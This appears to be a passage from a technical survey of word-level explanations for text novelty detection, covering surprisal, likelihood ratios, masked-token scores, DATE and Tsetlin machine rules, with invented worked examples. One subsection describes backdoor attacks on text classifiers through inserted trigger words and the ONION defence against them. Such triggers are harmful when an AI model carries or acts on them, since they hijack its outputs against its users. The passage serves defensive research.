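*Anomaly-Injected Deep Support Vector Data Description for Text Outlier Detection* (2021) adapts Deep SVDD to text. Deep SVDD trains a network $\phi$ to place normal examples near a centre $c$, and the novelty score is based on the squared distance $\|\phi(x)-c\|^2$. Dividing this score among the words requires gradients or word deletion.

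In *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2021) built the explanation into the detector instead. Their network, FCDD, outputs a heatmap and is trained so that the heatmap's values add up to a large total for anomalies and a small one for normal examples. They tested it on images, not text. Yuan and Wu list two other one-class models with explanations. One combines an autoencoder with a one-class SVM for tables and images, and the other uses attention to find unusual events in computer logs. For text, the closest recent counterpart to FCDD is TokenCore, the token-level detector by Cao and colleagues.

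Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection*, address a weakness of Deep SVDD: the network can learn to map every input to the same point, which makes the score useless. They add a few labelled anomalies to the training data and require a margin between these and the normal examples. They also express the centre $c$ and radius $R$ of the normal region through the weights $w$ and bias $b$ of the network's last layer:

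$$\|\phi(x)-c\|^2-R^2=\|\phi(x)\|^2+w\cdot\phi(x)+b,\qquad w=-2c,\quad b=c\cdot c-R^2.$$

Apart from the constant $b$, the right-hand side is a sum over the coordinates of $\phi(x)$, so a developer can see which coordinates place an input outside the normal region. These coordinates are learned features rather than words, so a version for text would still have to trace them back to the input. Yang and colleagues tested their method only on images and tables. The method also needs examples of anomalies, which the forum moderator may not have.

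## Word surprise in language models

Kauffmann and colleagues had to pass a one-class SVM's distance back through two layers to get word scores. A language model needs no such step, because the negative log-likelihood of a text is exactly a sum of surprisals:

$$-\log p(x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}s_t,\qquad s_t=-\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t}).$$

The surprisals satisfy completeness, with an empty text as the reference, and a single pass through the model produces all of them. But completeness only guarantees that the total is right. Word order, rare words and the length of the text can still make the division among words misleading.

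### Surprise falls on the later word

Suppose a model trained on cricket and football reports reads "The bowler took the penalty." Both nouns are familiar, and the model gives each a probability of 0.1 in its position when the other noun is unknown. But bowlers rarely take penalties, so after "bowler" the probability of "penalty" drops to 0.001. With natural logarithms, "bowler" has a surprisal of 2.3 and "penalty" has 6.9. If the writer had mentioned the penalty first, "penalty" would have had 2.3 and "bowler" 6.9. The combination makes the sentence odd, but whichever word comes second always gets the higher surprisal.

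Deleting a word and adding up the surprisals again also captures its influence on later words. The change in the total is

$$s_i+\sum_{t>i}\big[s_t-s_t^{(-i)}\big],$$

where $s_t^{(-i)}$ is the surprisal of token $t$ after the deletion of word $i$. Deleting "bowler" removes its own 2.3 and lowers the surprisal of "penalty" from 6.9 to 2.3, so its effect is 6.9. Deleting "penalty" has the same effect.

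Words that predict each other cause a different problem. A fine-tuned model may still have learned from general pretraining that "scrum" and "lineout" occur together. Suppose each word has a probability of 0.0001 on its own and 0.5 when the other is present. The table compares three ways of dividing the surprise between them, ignoring all other words in the text.

| Word | Surprisal in reading order | Effect of deletion | Shapley value |
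|---|---|---|---|
| bowler | 2.3 | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| penalty | 6.9 | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| scrum (first) | 9.2 | 0.7 | 4.95 |
| lineout (second) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 4.95 |

Surprisal scores each word as it is added to the text in a single order, the order of reading. The scores sum to the correct total, as Shapley values do, whereas deletion counts conflicts between words twice and gives redundant words almost no credit. If "scrum" is highlighted and "lineout" is not, "lineout" may still have been unfamiliar from the training reports, since its score may be low only because "scrum" came first.

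*Text vectorization via transformer-based language models and n-gram perplexities* (2023) changed one word in each of 8,188 sentences and tested whether perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal, was highest at that position. It was highest there in 18.6% of sentences where a random dictionary word replaced the original, 17.3% where a word was inserted, and 10.4% where one was removed, compared with 2.0%, 3.1% and 5.8% for random guesses. The method scores short runs of words rather than single tokens, so this is only a rough test of surprisal. Still, the perplexity peak missed more than four in five random replacements, which ought to be easy to spot.

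### Rare names and long texts

Many of those misses probably come from words that are rare in any text. In *A framework for anomaly detection using language modeling*, Nourbakhsh and Bang (2019) warn that a system for correcting transcripts of companies' investor calls may treat the names of executives or newly acquired firms as anomalies. They expect this to be worst for models pretrained on general text that lacks the field's terms. The paper describes possible uses in finance but reports no experiments.

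In one of its examples, a chief executive says "Now investments will be made in Asia", but the transcript has "No investments will be made in Asia." "No" is a common way to start a sentence, so its surprisal would be modest. An unfamiliar surname in the next sentence would probably have a much higher surprisal, although the surname is correct and "No" reverses the meaning.

A word's contribution to the novelty score also depends on the length of the text. The usual score is the average surprisal, so a token with surprisal $s_t$ contributes $s_t/T$ in a text of $T$ tokens. A word with a surprisal of 9.2 contributes 0.46 to a text of 20 tokens and 0.046 to a text of 200. With a fixed cut-off on $s_t/T$, a word could be highlighted in a short text but not in a long one, even if it were equally unexpected in both.

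These contributions are also never negative, so every word appears to make the text more novel, including "the". A developer can fix this by subtracting the average surprisal per token in the training data, $m$:

$$a_t=\frac{s_t-m}{T},\qquad \sum_t a_t=N(x)-m.$$

The reference is now a typical text instead of an empty one. If $m$ is 4, "scrum" gets $(9.2-4)/20=+0.26$ in a 20-token text, while a "the" with a surprisal of 1.6 gets −0.12. Similarly, if we ignore effects on later words, deleting word $i$ lowers the average surprisal by $(s_i-\bar s)/(T-1)$, where $\bar s$ is the text's own average. Words less surprising than the rest of the text therefore get negative values.

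Dropping the average would bring back the bias towards short texts. Arora and colleagues used paragraph-long film reviews as the familiar texts and sentences from film reviews as the novel ones. They found that the total log-likelihood had an AUROC close to zero, and that averaging raised it to 96.9%.

### Subtracting the surprisal under a general model

The likelihood ratio, first used on DNA, corrects for words that are rare everywhere. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to predict the sequences of known bacteria and used its likelihood to look for unknown ones, with an AUROC of only 0.626. They found that the likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence, a general property that is a poor guide to whether the bacterium is new.

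To fix this, they trained a second network on copies of the same data with randomly substituted letters. Substituting 10% to 20% of the letters worked well in most experiments. The substitutions destroyed the patterns specific to the known bacteria but kept the general statistics, so subtracting one log-likelihood from the other removed most of what the two networks had in common. The tests used genomes and images. They mention text only as an analogy, in which very common words are the background and topic words are the informative part.

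Zhang and colleagues, whose formula appeared in the first section, use a general large language model in place of the second network. Each token's score is its term in that formula:

$$a_t=s_t^{\text{domain}}-s_t^{\text{general}}.$$

The following probabilities are invented. The domain model has learned from cricket and football reports, and the general model from text of all kinds.

| Word | Domain probability | General probability | Domain surprisal | Ratio score |
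|---|---|---|---|---|
| a rare surname | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 13.8 | 0 |
| scrum | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 9.2 | +2.3 |
| wicket | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 4.6 | −4.6 |
| the | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0 |

Surprisal ranks the surname above "scrum", but the ratio ranks "scrum" higher. The surname is equally unlikely in both models, so it is not evidence of a new subject, while "scrum" is ten times as likely in general text as in the domain. The ratio also gives negative scores to words typical of the domain, such as "wicket", without subtracting an average.

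The ratio score does not fix the problem of word order and can make it worse. Suppose that fine-tuning has removed the association between "scrum" and "lineout" from the domain model. After "scrum", the general model gives "lineout" a probability of 0.05, but the domain model gives it only 0.0001. The ratio score is then 6.2 for "lineout" and 2.3 for "scrum". "Lineout" scores higher because "scrum" makes it predictable in the general model but not in the domain model.

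The choice of general model determines which words cancel. Zhang and colleagues point out that using likelihood alone amounts to assuming that novel text follows a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely. Subtracting a uniform model takes the same amount from each token, so their ranking doesn't change. Nourbakhsh and Bang describe earlier work on financial filings that compared each phrase with the company's previous filings, filings from the same sector, and filings from companies of similar market value. A phrase could be unusual in only some of these comparisons.

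Further results from Zhang and colleagues indicate when the correction helps. The table gives AUROCs for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned only on the familiar texts.

| Test | Likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| User requests, ROSTD | 0.960 | 0.994 |
| User requests, SNIPS | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| User requests, CLINC150 | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Spam among Enron emails | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| Spam, SpamAssassin emails | 0.964 | 0.960 |
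| Spam among text messages | 0.960 | 0.866 |

The first three rows are semantic shifts, and the ratio did better on all of them. It did worse on text messages, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to deliberate misspellings, which spammers use to get past filters. The ratio relies on the assumption that novel text is still natural language. A spelling like "fr33" is very unlikely under both models, so most of its surprisal cancels, as it does for the rare surname. The ratio therefore gives low scores to the words that a moderator looking for spam would want to see.

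If the developer has examples of spam, they can fine-tune the general model on them, which raises the AUROC on text messages to 1.000. The word scores then measure how strongly each word distinguishes spam from ordinary messages, rather than how novel it is relative to ordinary messages alone.

Short texts are another difficulty. For a model fine-tuned on mathematics problems, the ratio on general-knowledge questions from SQuAD had an AUROC of 0.214, much worse than guessing. Zhang and colleagues therefore had the fine-tuned model answer each question and scored the answer given the question, which raised the AUROC to 0.739. In one example, the model answers a question about US nuclear power plants by needlessly calculating percentages. Dividing this score among tokens would highlight words in the model's answer rather than in the user's question. To find out which of the user's words mattered,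 a developer would have to change the question and generate a new answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested the ratio as a detector of whole texts but did not test its token scores. SIM and TokenCore, the other recent methods described earlier for locating unusual tokens, rely on embeddings. Whether ratio scores locate novel words more accurately than these two methods is an open question, but the rare surname example gives a clear reason to prefer ratio scores to plain surprisal.

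### Masked words

BERT and similar models predict a hidden word from the text on both sides of it. The corresponding surprisal is

$$s_t^{\text{mask}}=-\log p(x_t\mid x_{\setminus t}),$$

where $x_{\setminus t}$ is the text with token $t$ masked. Both "bowler" and "penalty" would now be surprising, whichever came first. If the model's probabilities were fully consistent, the masked surprisals would equal the deletion column in the first table, including its low values for "scrum" and "lineout". They generally do not add up to the negative log-likelihood of the text, so they are complete only for a novelty score that a developer defines as their sum. They also take one pass per token instead of one per text.

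Mai, Davies and Griffin (2022), in *Self-Supervised Losses for One-Class Textual Anomaly Detection*, used a faster version for detection. They fine-tuned BERT on normal texts, masked a random 15% of the tokens in each new text, and used the prediction error as the novelty score. In a text of 200 tokens, each random draw scores only 30. Getting a score for every word therefore requires many draws or a separate mask for each token.

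They compared this score with perplexity from next-token prediction, with a contrastive method that compares whole sentences, and with several existing detectors, including CVDD and DATE. Fine-tuning BERT with these objectives raised the AUROC by 11.6% on average for texts from new categories and by 22.8% for texts with shuffled words. The best objective depended on the type of anomaly. When they shuffled blocks of four words instead of single words, which preserves more of the original order, the AUROC fell by 4% for next-token prediction and by 11% for masked prediction.

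In one example, the headline "voip gaining ground despite cost concerns" is shuffled into "concerns voip despite cost ground gaining". Both versions contain the same words, but a token score would still highlight some of them in the shuffled one, and the reader might take "voip" for a new topic when only the order had changed.

### DATE and replaced tokens

*DATE*, the replaced-token detector from the previous section, has a second training task. It predicts, for the text as a whole, which of a fixed set of masking patterns determined the positions of the replacements. On AG News, a collection of news articles on four topics, there were 50 patterns, each covering half of the tokens.

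The replacements could come from a trained language model, but tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary worked slightly better. The researchers also trained all embeddings from scratch, because pretraining on general text would have exposed the model to the topics it was supposed to identify as novel.

Each semi-supervised test treated one topic as normal and the other three as novel. The AUROC averaged 90.0% across the four topics, compared with 84.0% for the one-class SVM and 83.1% for CVDD. Training only on the token task gave 89.4% and training only on the pattern task gave 85.9%, so the token task, which produces the word scores, contributed more to the result. On newsgroup posts, AUROC ranged from 69.7% with science as the normal topic to 92.1% with computing.

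DATE's token scores are closer to likelihood ratios than they look. Suppose a perfect detector knows the domain probability $p$ of a token in its context, half of the tokens are replacements, and each replacement has a probability of $q$. The novelty score of the token is then

$$1-P(\text{original})=\frac{q}{p+q}.$$

With random replacements from a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, $q$ is about 0.000033. "Scrum", with $p=0.0001$, scores 0.25, and the rare surname, with $p=0.000001$, scores 0.97. The surname again scores higher because a uniform distribution does not correct for rarity. However, the score cannot exceed 1, so a single name can add at most 0.05 to the average of a 20-token text, whereas surprisal has no upper limit. A trained generator that proposed plausible names would give them even higher scores, because $q$ would be larger and $p$ would stay the same.

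This calculation leaves out the errors of a real detector, which also reads corrupted text during training and uncorrupted text afterwards. *DATE* supports its word scores with coloured examples. A detector trained on sports news highlighted political words in a report from Hong Kong, and one trained on science and technology highlighted words about flooding in Panama. Both results are plausible, but the paper does not measure how often the highlighted words are the right ones. A few words also had raised scores in one normal business article.

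Mai and colleagues later found that simply fine-tuning a pretrained transformer worked better than DATE for detecting anomalies, particularly when the normal texts covered several categories. They did not examine which tokens either method would highlight.

### ONION and inserted words

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, used perplexity to defend classifiers against backdoor attacks. In such an attack, someone trains a classifier to give a chosen answer whenever a trigger appears in the text. The trigger is often a meaningless string, such as "cf", inserted into an otherwise normal sentence. ONION uses perplexity to look for the inserted word and deletes what it finds before the classifier reads the text.

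It scores each word by how much perplexity falls when the word is removed:

$$f_i=\mathrm{PPL}(x)-\mathrm{PPL}(x\setminus i).$$

ONION computes perplexity with GPT-2, a general language model, so its score measures whether a word disrupts fluent English. "Scrum" would be unusual in a cricket report but would not necessarily make the English less fluent. ONION is therefore a method for finding inserted words, and its results are not evidence about explanations of novelty.

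In tests with five types of attack on two kinds of classifier, ONION reduced the attacks' success rate by 56 percentage points on average and lowered accuracy on normal texts by about one point. In a closer analysis of film-review sentences with one inserted trigger, Qi and colleagues found that ONION removed 76% of the triggers, and that 56% of the words it removed were triggers. The attack succeeded 18% of the time when ONION removed the trigger and every time it didn't, regardless of how many other words it removed.

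The words ONION removed by mistake were mostly rare. Their average frequency rank in GPT-2's training text was 637,106, compared with 148,340 for the whole dataset. These errors do little harm in ONION, because deleting a few harmless words seldom changes the classifier's output, but a person reading a highlighted text would have to pick out the wrongly highlighted words by hand.

Text length also affects the perplexity score. Suppose the average surprisal is 5, so the perplexity is about 148, and deleting a word removes only that word's surprisal of 13.8. In a 20-word text, perplexity drops by 55. In a 200-word text, it drops by 6.4. A single threshold for both would miss the word in the longer text. This may partly explain why ONION failed on long film reviews in a later comparison, *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023). That paper's defence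 reduced attack success by 48.3 points on average, 4.0 more than ONION, and ran about three times as fast because ONION needs a separate GPT-2 pass for each word.

Other defences use a different language model or address a different kind of attack. *MSDT* (2022) scores words with a masked language model. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) addresses attacks whose trigger is a sentence structure. ONION does poorly against these attacks because the attacker inserts no odd word, so no single deletion stands out.

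### What likelihood and confidence highlight

A developer choosing between likelihood and classifier confidence should expect different highlights from each. The table adds four dataset pairs from Arora and colleagues' comparison to the two described in the first section, again with AUROCs.

| Familiar texts | Novel texts | Main shift | Likelihood | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 4 categories | Wikipedia, 10 others | Semantic | 75.4% | 88.8% |
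| Long film reviews | Business reviews | Background | 77.9% | 67.1% |
| Image captions, SNLI | Mixed genres, MNLI | Background | 96.7% | 75.6% |
| Mixed genres, MNLI | Another inference dataset, RTE | Background | 68.0% | 76.5% |

The last row is the only background shift where confidence did better. In the two middle rows, the words that affect the likelihood but not the label could include the vocabulary of restaurants or government reports. A faithful attribution of the confidence score would assign these words little or no weight and concentrate on words that favour one label over another. In a semantic shift, the new topic words still affect the likelihood, but so does every unusual name and phrase around them.

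Good detection does not imply informative word scores, as an invented calculation shows. Suppose the texts have 200 tokens, and surprisal varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 3. If the tokens are independent, the average surprisal of a text has a standard deviation of $3/\sqrt{200}=0.21$. Now take two kinds of novel text:

- In a semantic shift, five topic words each have 3 extra units of surprisal. The average rises by only 0.075, and the AUROC is about 60%.
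- In a background shift, every token has 0.5 extra. The average rises by 0.5, and the AUROC is about 95%.

The detector does far better on the background shift, but the shift raises each word's surprise too little to notice among ordinary variation. The five topic words are much more likely to stand out, although the detector would miss most texts that contain them. The exact figures mean little because real tokens are not independent.

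Arora and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on word counts from both groups of texts, to estimate how well a detector could do if it had seen the novel texts. It reached at least 96.7% on every background shift in the main comparison, but only 72.0% on the news categories, below the confidence score's 78.9%. Given a large collection from each group, word counts are enough to separate the two groups in most of these background shifts. This answers the contrast question for the collection, but it does not mean that a single flagged review contains one decisive word.

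How the two scores compare also depends on the size of the classifier. With a larger RoBERTa, confidence did much better on the shift from film reviews to business reviews and closed the gap with likelihood. Arora and colleagues suspect that the larger model learned some background features. Its confidence attributions might then include words unrelated to the label, so a developer who switches to a larger classifier should check the highlights again.

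The likelihood score and its word scores both fail on repetitive text. In one test, Arora and colleagues added the phrase "and true is true" five times to the first sentence of each pair. The AUROC of likelihood was 19.6%, so the altered texts usually scored as more familiar than the originals. Suppose a text has 20 words with an average surprisal of 5. The words in the first copy of the phrase might also average 5, but the model can predict the other 16 added words almost perfectly, with a surprisal of perhaps 0.1 each. The average for the whole text falls to 3.0. The repeated words, which any reader would notice first, get the lowest scores in the text. A likelihood ratio would not help, since a general model would also predict them.

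For texts with one misspelt word in the first sentence, the detector's AUROC was 43.9%, slightly worse than guessing. The misspelt word may well have had high surprisal, but averaging it with the other words would have masked it in the overall score. In such cases the token scores could be more useful than the overall score, as long as the user does not present them as the reason for a flag when the detector did not raise one.

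Later work has weakened the case for using likelihood to detect background shifts. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023) reports near-perfect detection of texts from other domains using distances between embeddings from a pretrained language model, without fine-tuning. But these distances don't include a surprisal for each token, so the developer would again have to trace the score back to the words.

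## Word scores from the rules of a Tsetlin machine

A Tsetlin machine classifies texts with rules that consist of words, so a developer doesn't have to trace its score back through embeddings. Bhattarai and colleagues used such rules to score whole documents for novelty in 2020, and later to score single words. However, the word scores come from a second machine that has to be trained on a collection of novel texts.

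### How the machine learns its rules

A Tsetlin machine that classifies text usually takes as input which vocabulary words are present, ignoring their order and how often they occur. Each word gives two literals. "Rugby" is true if the text contains the word, and "not rugby" is true if it does not. A clause joins literals with "and", so "ball and wicket and not goal" matches texts that contain "ball" and "wicket" but not "goal".

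Each class has its own clauses. Half have positive polarity and vote for the class when they match, and half have negative polarity and vote against it. The sum of the votes is

$$v(x)=\sum_j C_j^{+}(x)-\sum_j C_j^{-}(x),$$

and the machine picks the class with the highest sum.

Saha, Zadorozhny and Granmo (2023), in *Efficient Data Fusion using the Tsetlin Machine*, describe the learning step by step. For every literal, a clause has a Tsetlin automaton, which works like a counter. The clause includes the literal when the counter is in the upper half of its range. A reward moves the counter away from the middle, and a penalty moves it towards the middle, where it can cross over and reverse the choice. Training texts trigger two types of feedback:

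- Type I feedback teaches a clause to recognise texts it should match. It goes to positive clauses when the text belongs to the class and to negative clauses when it does not. If the clause matches, each true literal moves towards inclusion with a probability of $(s-1)/s$. If the clause does not match, or the literal is false, the literal moves towards exclusion with a probability of $1/s$.
- Type II feedback stops a clause from matching texts it should not. It goes to positive clauses when the text does not belong to the class and to negative clauses when it does. If the clause matches, the literals that are false in the text move towards inclusion, because any one of them would prevent the match.

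Suppose a positive clause for cricket consists only of "ball". A cricket report with "ball" and "wicket" pushes both words towards inclusion in the clause. A football report with "ball" and "goal" also matches the clause, so Type II feedback pushes "wicket" and "not goal" towards inclusion. The clause may become "ball and wicket".

The developer sets $s$ and a voting target $T$. A higher $s$ produces longer clauses that match fewer texts. The target limits how many clauses learn the same pattern, because a text from the class triggers feedback with probability $(T-v)/2T$, where $v$ is the sum of the clauses' votes. With $T=50$, this probability is 50% when the votes cancel, 25% when the sum is 25, and zero once the sum reaches 50. The remaining clauses can then learn other patterns.

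### Counting the clauses that match

For novelty detection, Bhattarai and colleagues train the machine on the known classes and count how many clauses match a new text. They ignore polarity, because positive and negative clauses both describe patterns in the training data. They call the count a novelty score, although it is higher for familiar texts. The formula for rule scores in the first section therefore subtracts this count from the total number of clauses.

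Leave-one-out is easy to interpret for this score because a word's attribution is the number of clauses that it alone prevents from matching, minus the number of matching clauses that require it. The table shows an invented machine with four clauses and the text "rugby match ball".

| Clause | Full text | Without "rugby" | Without "match" | Without "ball" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| match and ball | matches | matches | – | – |
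| match and not wicket | matches | matches | – | matches |
| ball and not rugby | – | matches | – | – |
| ball and wicket | – | – | – | – |
| **Novelty score** | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| **Attribution of the deleted word** | | +1 | −2 | −1 |

"Rugby" gets a positive attribution only because one clause contains "not rugby". Such a clause can arise even if the machine never trains on a rugby report. In a worked example from the 2020 paper, the vocabulary covers the whole dataset, including the novel class, so "not rugby" would be true in every cricket and football report. Type I feedback could therefore add it to clauses without affecting accuracy. Helin, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in the Tsetlin Machine*, suggest that this also happens with numerical data, and more often when $s$ is large. If the vocabulary came from the training texts alone, "rugby" would have no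 literal and its attribution would be zero.

Saha and colleagues tested how the count changes on posts about new topics. They trained a machine on newsgroup posts about computer graphics and medicine, then gave it posts from two other newsgroups. The table shows the average number of matching clauses from the graphics class and the average difference between the two classes' weighted vote sums.

| Posts | Matching clauses | Difference in votes |
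|---|---|---|
| Graphics and medicine (known) | 22.1 | 6,496 |
| Microsoft Windows (new, related) | 17.7 | 3,799 |
| Items for sale (new, unrelated) | 9.8 | 2,193 |
| Graphics, misclassified as medicine | 11.2 | 1,439 |
| Medicine, misclassified as graphics | 10.4 | 1,603 |

Posts on the unrelated topic matched fewer than half as many clauses as posts on known topics, while posts on the related topic came much closer. But posts on known topics that the machine misclassified matched almost as few clauses as the advertisements. A low count can therefore mean a new topic or an unclear post about a known one.

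The count also distinguishes missing evidence from conflicting evidence, which the vote sum does not. Helin and colleagues turn the vote sum into a class probability, $\frac12(1+v/T)$. A text that matches no clauses gets 0.5, and so does one that matches equal numbers of positive and negative clauses. Their experiments used simulated data and images, not text. On CIFAR-10, the photographs with the lowest counts were blurred and low in contrast when $s$ was large, and nearly monochrome when $s$ was small.

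In the 2020 paper, the machine produces four counts, one for each polarity in each of the two known classes, and a second classifier uses them to decide whether the text is novel. With BBC Sport's rugby reports as the novel class, a small neural network reached 89.5% accuracy as the second classifier, while logistic regression on the same counts reached 70.2%. The network apparently used combinations of counts that a weighted sum cannot capture, so the simple attribution above would not fully explain its decisions.

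This final classifier also learned from equal numbers of known and novel texts. That gave it an advantage over one-class methods such as the one-class SVM, which came second on BBC Sport with 83.5%. On abstracts from the Web of Science, where the known and novel classes share many words, nearest-neighbour distance did better than the Tsetlin machine (79.2% to 70.4%).

In the 2022 journal version of the word-level paper, Bhattarai and colleagues added a test in which they trained on one group of newsgroup topics at a time, without novel examples. The Tsetlin machine beat eight other detectors on five of the six groups, but its AUROC ranged from only 0.53 to 0.71.

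### Sorting words into two bags

To score words, Bhattarai and colleagues train a new Tsetlin machine with two classes, Known and Novel. They then put the words from its clauses into two bags, one for each class. A plain word goes into the bag of the class that its clause votes for, and a negated word goes into the other bag. For example, a negative clause of the Known class votes for Novel, so its plain words go into the Novel bag. A word goes in once for every clause that contains it.

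The score of word $i$ is its relative frequency in the novel bag divided by its relative frequency in the known bag:

$$\text{score}(i)=\frac{F_i^{N}\big/\sum_k F_k^{N}}{F_i^{K}\big/\sum_k F_k^{K}},$$

where $F_i^N$ and $F_i^K$ are the word's counts in the two bags. A score above 1 points towards the novel class. The idea comes from a standard statistical result: for a given rate of false alarms, the best test for novelty compares a text's probability under the novel distribution with its probability under the known one. The method replaces these unknown probabilities with word frequencies in the clauses. Unlike the token terms of a log-likelihood ratio, the scores do not add up to a score for the text.

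### The cricket and rugby example

The paper illustrates the method with the two sentences quoted in the first section, in which England wins a cricket match (known) and a rugby match (novel). It gives eight clauses, none of which contains a negated word.

| Class and polarity | Clause | Words go into |
|---|---|---|
| Known, positive | England, cricket, match, hit, six | known bag |
| Known, positive | cricket, six | known bag |
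| Known, negative | won, rugby, ball | novel bag |
| Known, negative | rugby, match | novel bag |
| Novel, positive | England, won, rugby, old | novel bag |
| Novel, positive | rugby, match, despite, old | novel bag |
| Novel, negative | cricket, won, six, ball | known bag |
| Novel, negative | cricket, hit, six | known bag |

The known bag has 14 words and the novel bag has 13. "Match" occurs once in the known bag and twice in the novel one, so its score is $(2/13)/(1/14)=2.15$.

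"Rugby" occurs four times in the novel bag and never in the known one. To avoid dividing by zero, the paper gives every word a minimum count of 1. If the size of the known bag stays at 14 despite this extra occurrence, the score of "rugby" is $(4/13)/(1/14)=4.31$. If the size rises to 15, the score is 4.62. The table compares both calculations with the printed scores.

| Word | Known count | Novel count | Bag size unchanged | Bag size raised by 1 | Printed |
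|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rugby | 0 | 4 | 4.31 | 4.62 | 4.651 |
| old | 0 | 2 | 2.15 | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| won | 1 | 2 | 2.15 | 2.15 | 2.169 |
| match | 1 | 2 | 2.15 | 2.15 | 2.169 |
| despite | 0 | 1 | 1.08 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| England | 1 | 1 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.070 |
| ball | 1 | 1 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.070 |
| hit | 2 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.535 |
| cricket | 4 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.271 |
| six | 4 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.271 |

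The printed scores for "old" and "despite" fit the larger bag size, while those for "hit", "cricket" and "six" fit the original one. The score of 4.651 for "rugby" fits neither and may be 4.615 with two digits swapped. These differences are small but affect the ranking, because "old" scores higher than "match" and "won" only if the minimum count makes the known bag larger. Otherwise the three words tie.

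The formula in the paper also conflicts with the minimum count. It assigns infinity to words that occur only in the novel bag and zero to words that occur only in the known bag, so "rugby", "old" and "despite" would all score infinity. The averages reported for the full experiments are finite, so those experiments presumably used the minimum count.

### Results on two datasets

In the BBC Sport experiment, Bhattarai and colleagues again treated the rugby reports as novel. They removed stop words, reduced the remaining words to their base forms, and trained a machine with 10,000 clauses. For 20 Newsgroups, the known topics were computer graphics and gun politics, and the novel topic was baseball. The table gives the average word scores, with standard deviations in brackets.

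| Words found in | BBC Sport: words | BBC Sport: score | 20 Newsgroups: words | 20 Newsgroups: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known texts only | 6,660 | 0.74 (0.23) | 23,133 | 0.99 (0.21) |
| Novel texts only | 1,941 | 1.31 (3.75) | 6,921 | 1.20 (1.04) |
| Both | 3,135 | 11.30 (316.93) | 5,786 | 3.04 (131.62) |

The shared words have the highest averages because a few of them have very high scores. On BBC Sport, 17 words with an average score of 1,941 account for about 10.5 of the shared words' average of 11.30. Most shared words score close to 1.

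Words found only in novel texts did not reliably get high scores. On BBC Sport, about 45% of them scored below 1, compared with 85% of the words found only in known texts. All words that occur once in the novel bag and never in the known bag get the same score, whatever they mean. A word gets a high score only if many clauses use it.

The highest-scoring words on BBC Sport were "rugby" (11,144), "nations" (10,000), "ireland" (468), "flyhalf" (55) and "lions" (38), followed by "scrumhalf" and "flanker". The lowest-scoring words included "manchester", "arsenal" and "cricket". On 20 Newsgroups, the top words were "team" (451), "baseball" (244) and "pitcher" (62). The top words plausibly describe the novel topics, but they also depend on the period. "Nations" probably ranks so high because the reports, from 2004 and 2005, covered the Six Nations tournament.

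The word rankings are more trustworthy than the score values. The first section gives clause counts for "rugby" of 5 for the known class and 215 for the novel one, a ratio of 43. If these are the bag counts, adjusting for bag size can only lower that ratio, because the known bag must be smaller than the novel one for some words found only in novel texts to score below 1. The score of 11,144 must therefore come from other counts or another calculation. On 20 Newsgroups, the paper reports an average score of 640.75 for the 33 shared words most typical of the novel class. With these words alone, the average for all 5,786 shared words would be at least 3.65, but the table gives 3.04.

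### Comparison with TF-IDF, attention and keyword extraction

Bhattarai and colleagues tested whether the scores separate novel from known texts by training a logistic regression on them and comparing the result with TF-IDF and attention weights. The attention weights came from an LSTM, a network that reads words in sequence. Researchers dispute whether such weights explain a model's output, but here they were only input to a classifier. The journal version makes the following claims about the clause scores.

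| Part of the paper | Compared with attention | Compared with TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|
| Results, BBC Sport | slightly worse | substantially better |
| Results, 20 Newsgroups | better | worse |
| Conclusion, both datasets | significantly better | significantly better |

The paper's conclusion contradicts its results. In the results sections, the clause scores came second on both datasets, behind attention on BBC Sport and behind TF-IDF on 20 Newsgroups. Yet the paper claims that the clause scores beat the baselines by a wide margin on 20 Newsgroups, immediately after saying that TF-IDF did better there. It attributes the win over attention to the dataset's large size and the loss to TF-IDF to the same dataset's moderate size. The 2021 preprint compared the clause scores only with TF-IDF and claimed that they did better on both datasets.

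The clause scores have an advantage over keyword extraction, which picks out important words from one collection without comparing it with another. The journal version lists the top words from four keyword extraction methods, and the table shows the first five for rugby.

| Method | Top five words |
|---|---|
| Clause scores | rugby, nations, ireland, flyhalf, lions |
| TopicRank | nations, game, player, side, wales |
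| YAKE | england, rugby, wales, nations, ireland |
| MultipartiteRank | nations, england, game, wales, player |
| BERT-MMR | nflstyle, july, wednesday, rugby, wordclass |

"Game" and "player" describe cricket and football just as well. YAKE ranks "england" first for rugby and third for the known sports. None of the four methods ranks "flyhalf" in its top ten. The paper evaluates these lists by inspection, and nobody rated how useful they were.

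### Scores for pairs of words

A word such as "apple" may be familiar as a fruit and new as a brand of phone. To capture context, Bhattarai and colleagues also score pairs of words that occur in the same clause:

$$\text{score}(i,k)=\frac{F_{ik}/m}{p_i\,p_k},$$

where $F_{ik}$ is the number of the novel class's $m$ clauses that contain both words, and $p_i$ and $p_k$ are the words' relative frequencies in the novel bag. They calculate the same score for the known class.

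In the rugby example, the novel class has four clauses. Two of them contain both "rugby" and "old", so the pair's score is $0.5/(4/13\times2/13)=10.6$. "England" and "won" occur together in only one clause, but they score 21.1 because "England" is rarer in the bag. The formula mixes shares of clauses with shares of words, so a score of 1 does not mean that two words are unrelated. It would mean that if all the frequencies were shares of clauses, and both pairs would then score 2.

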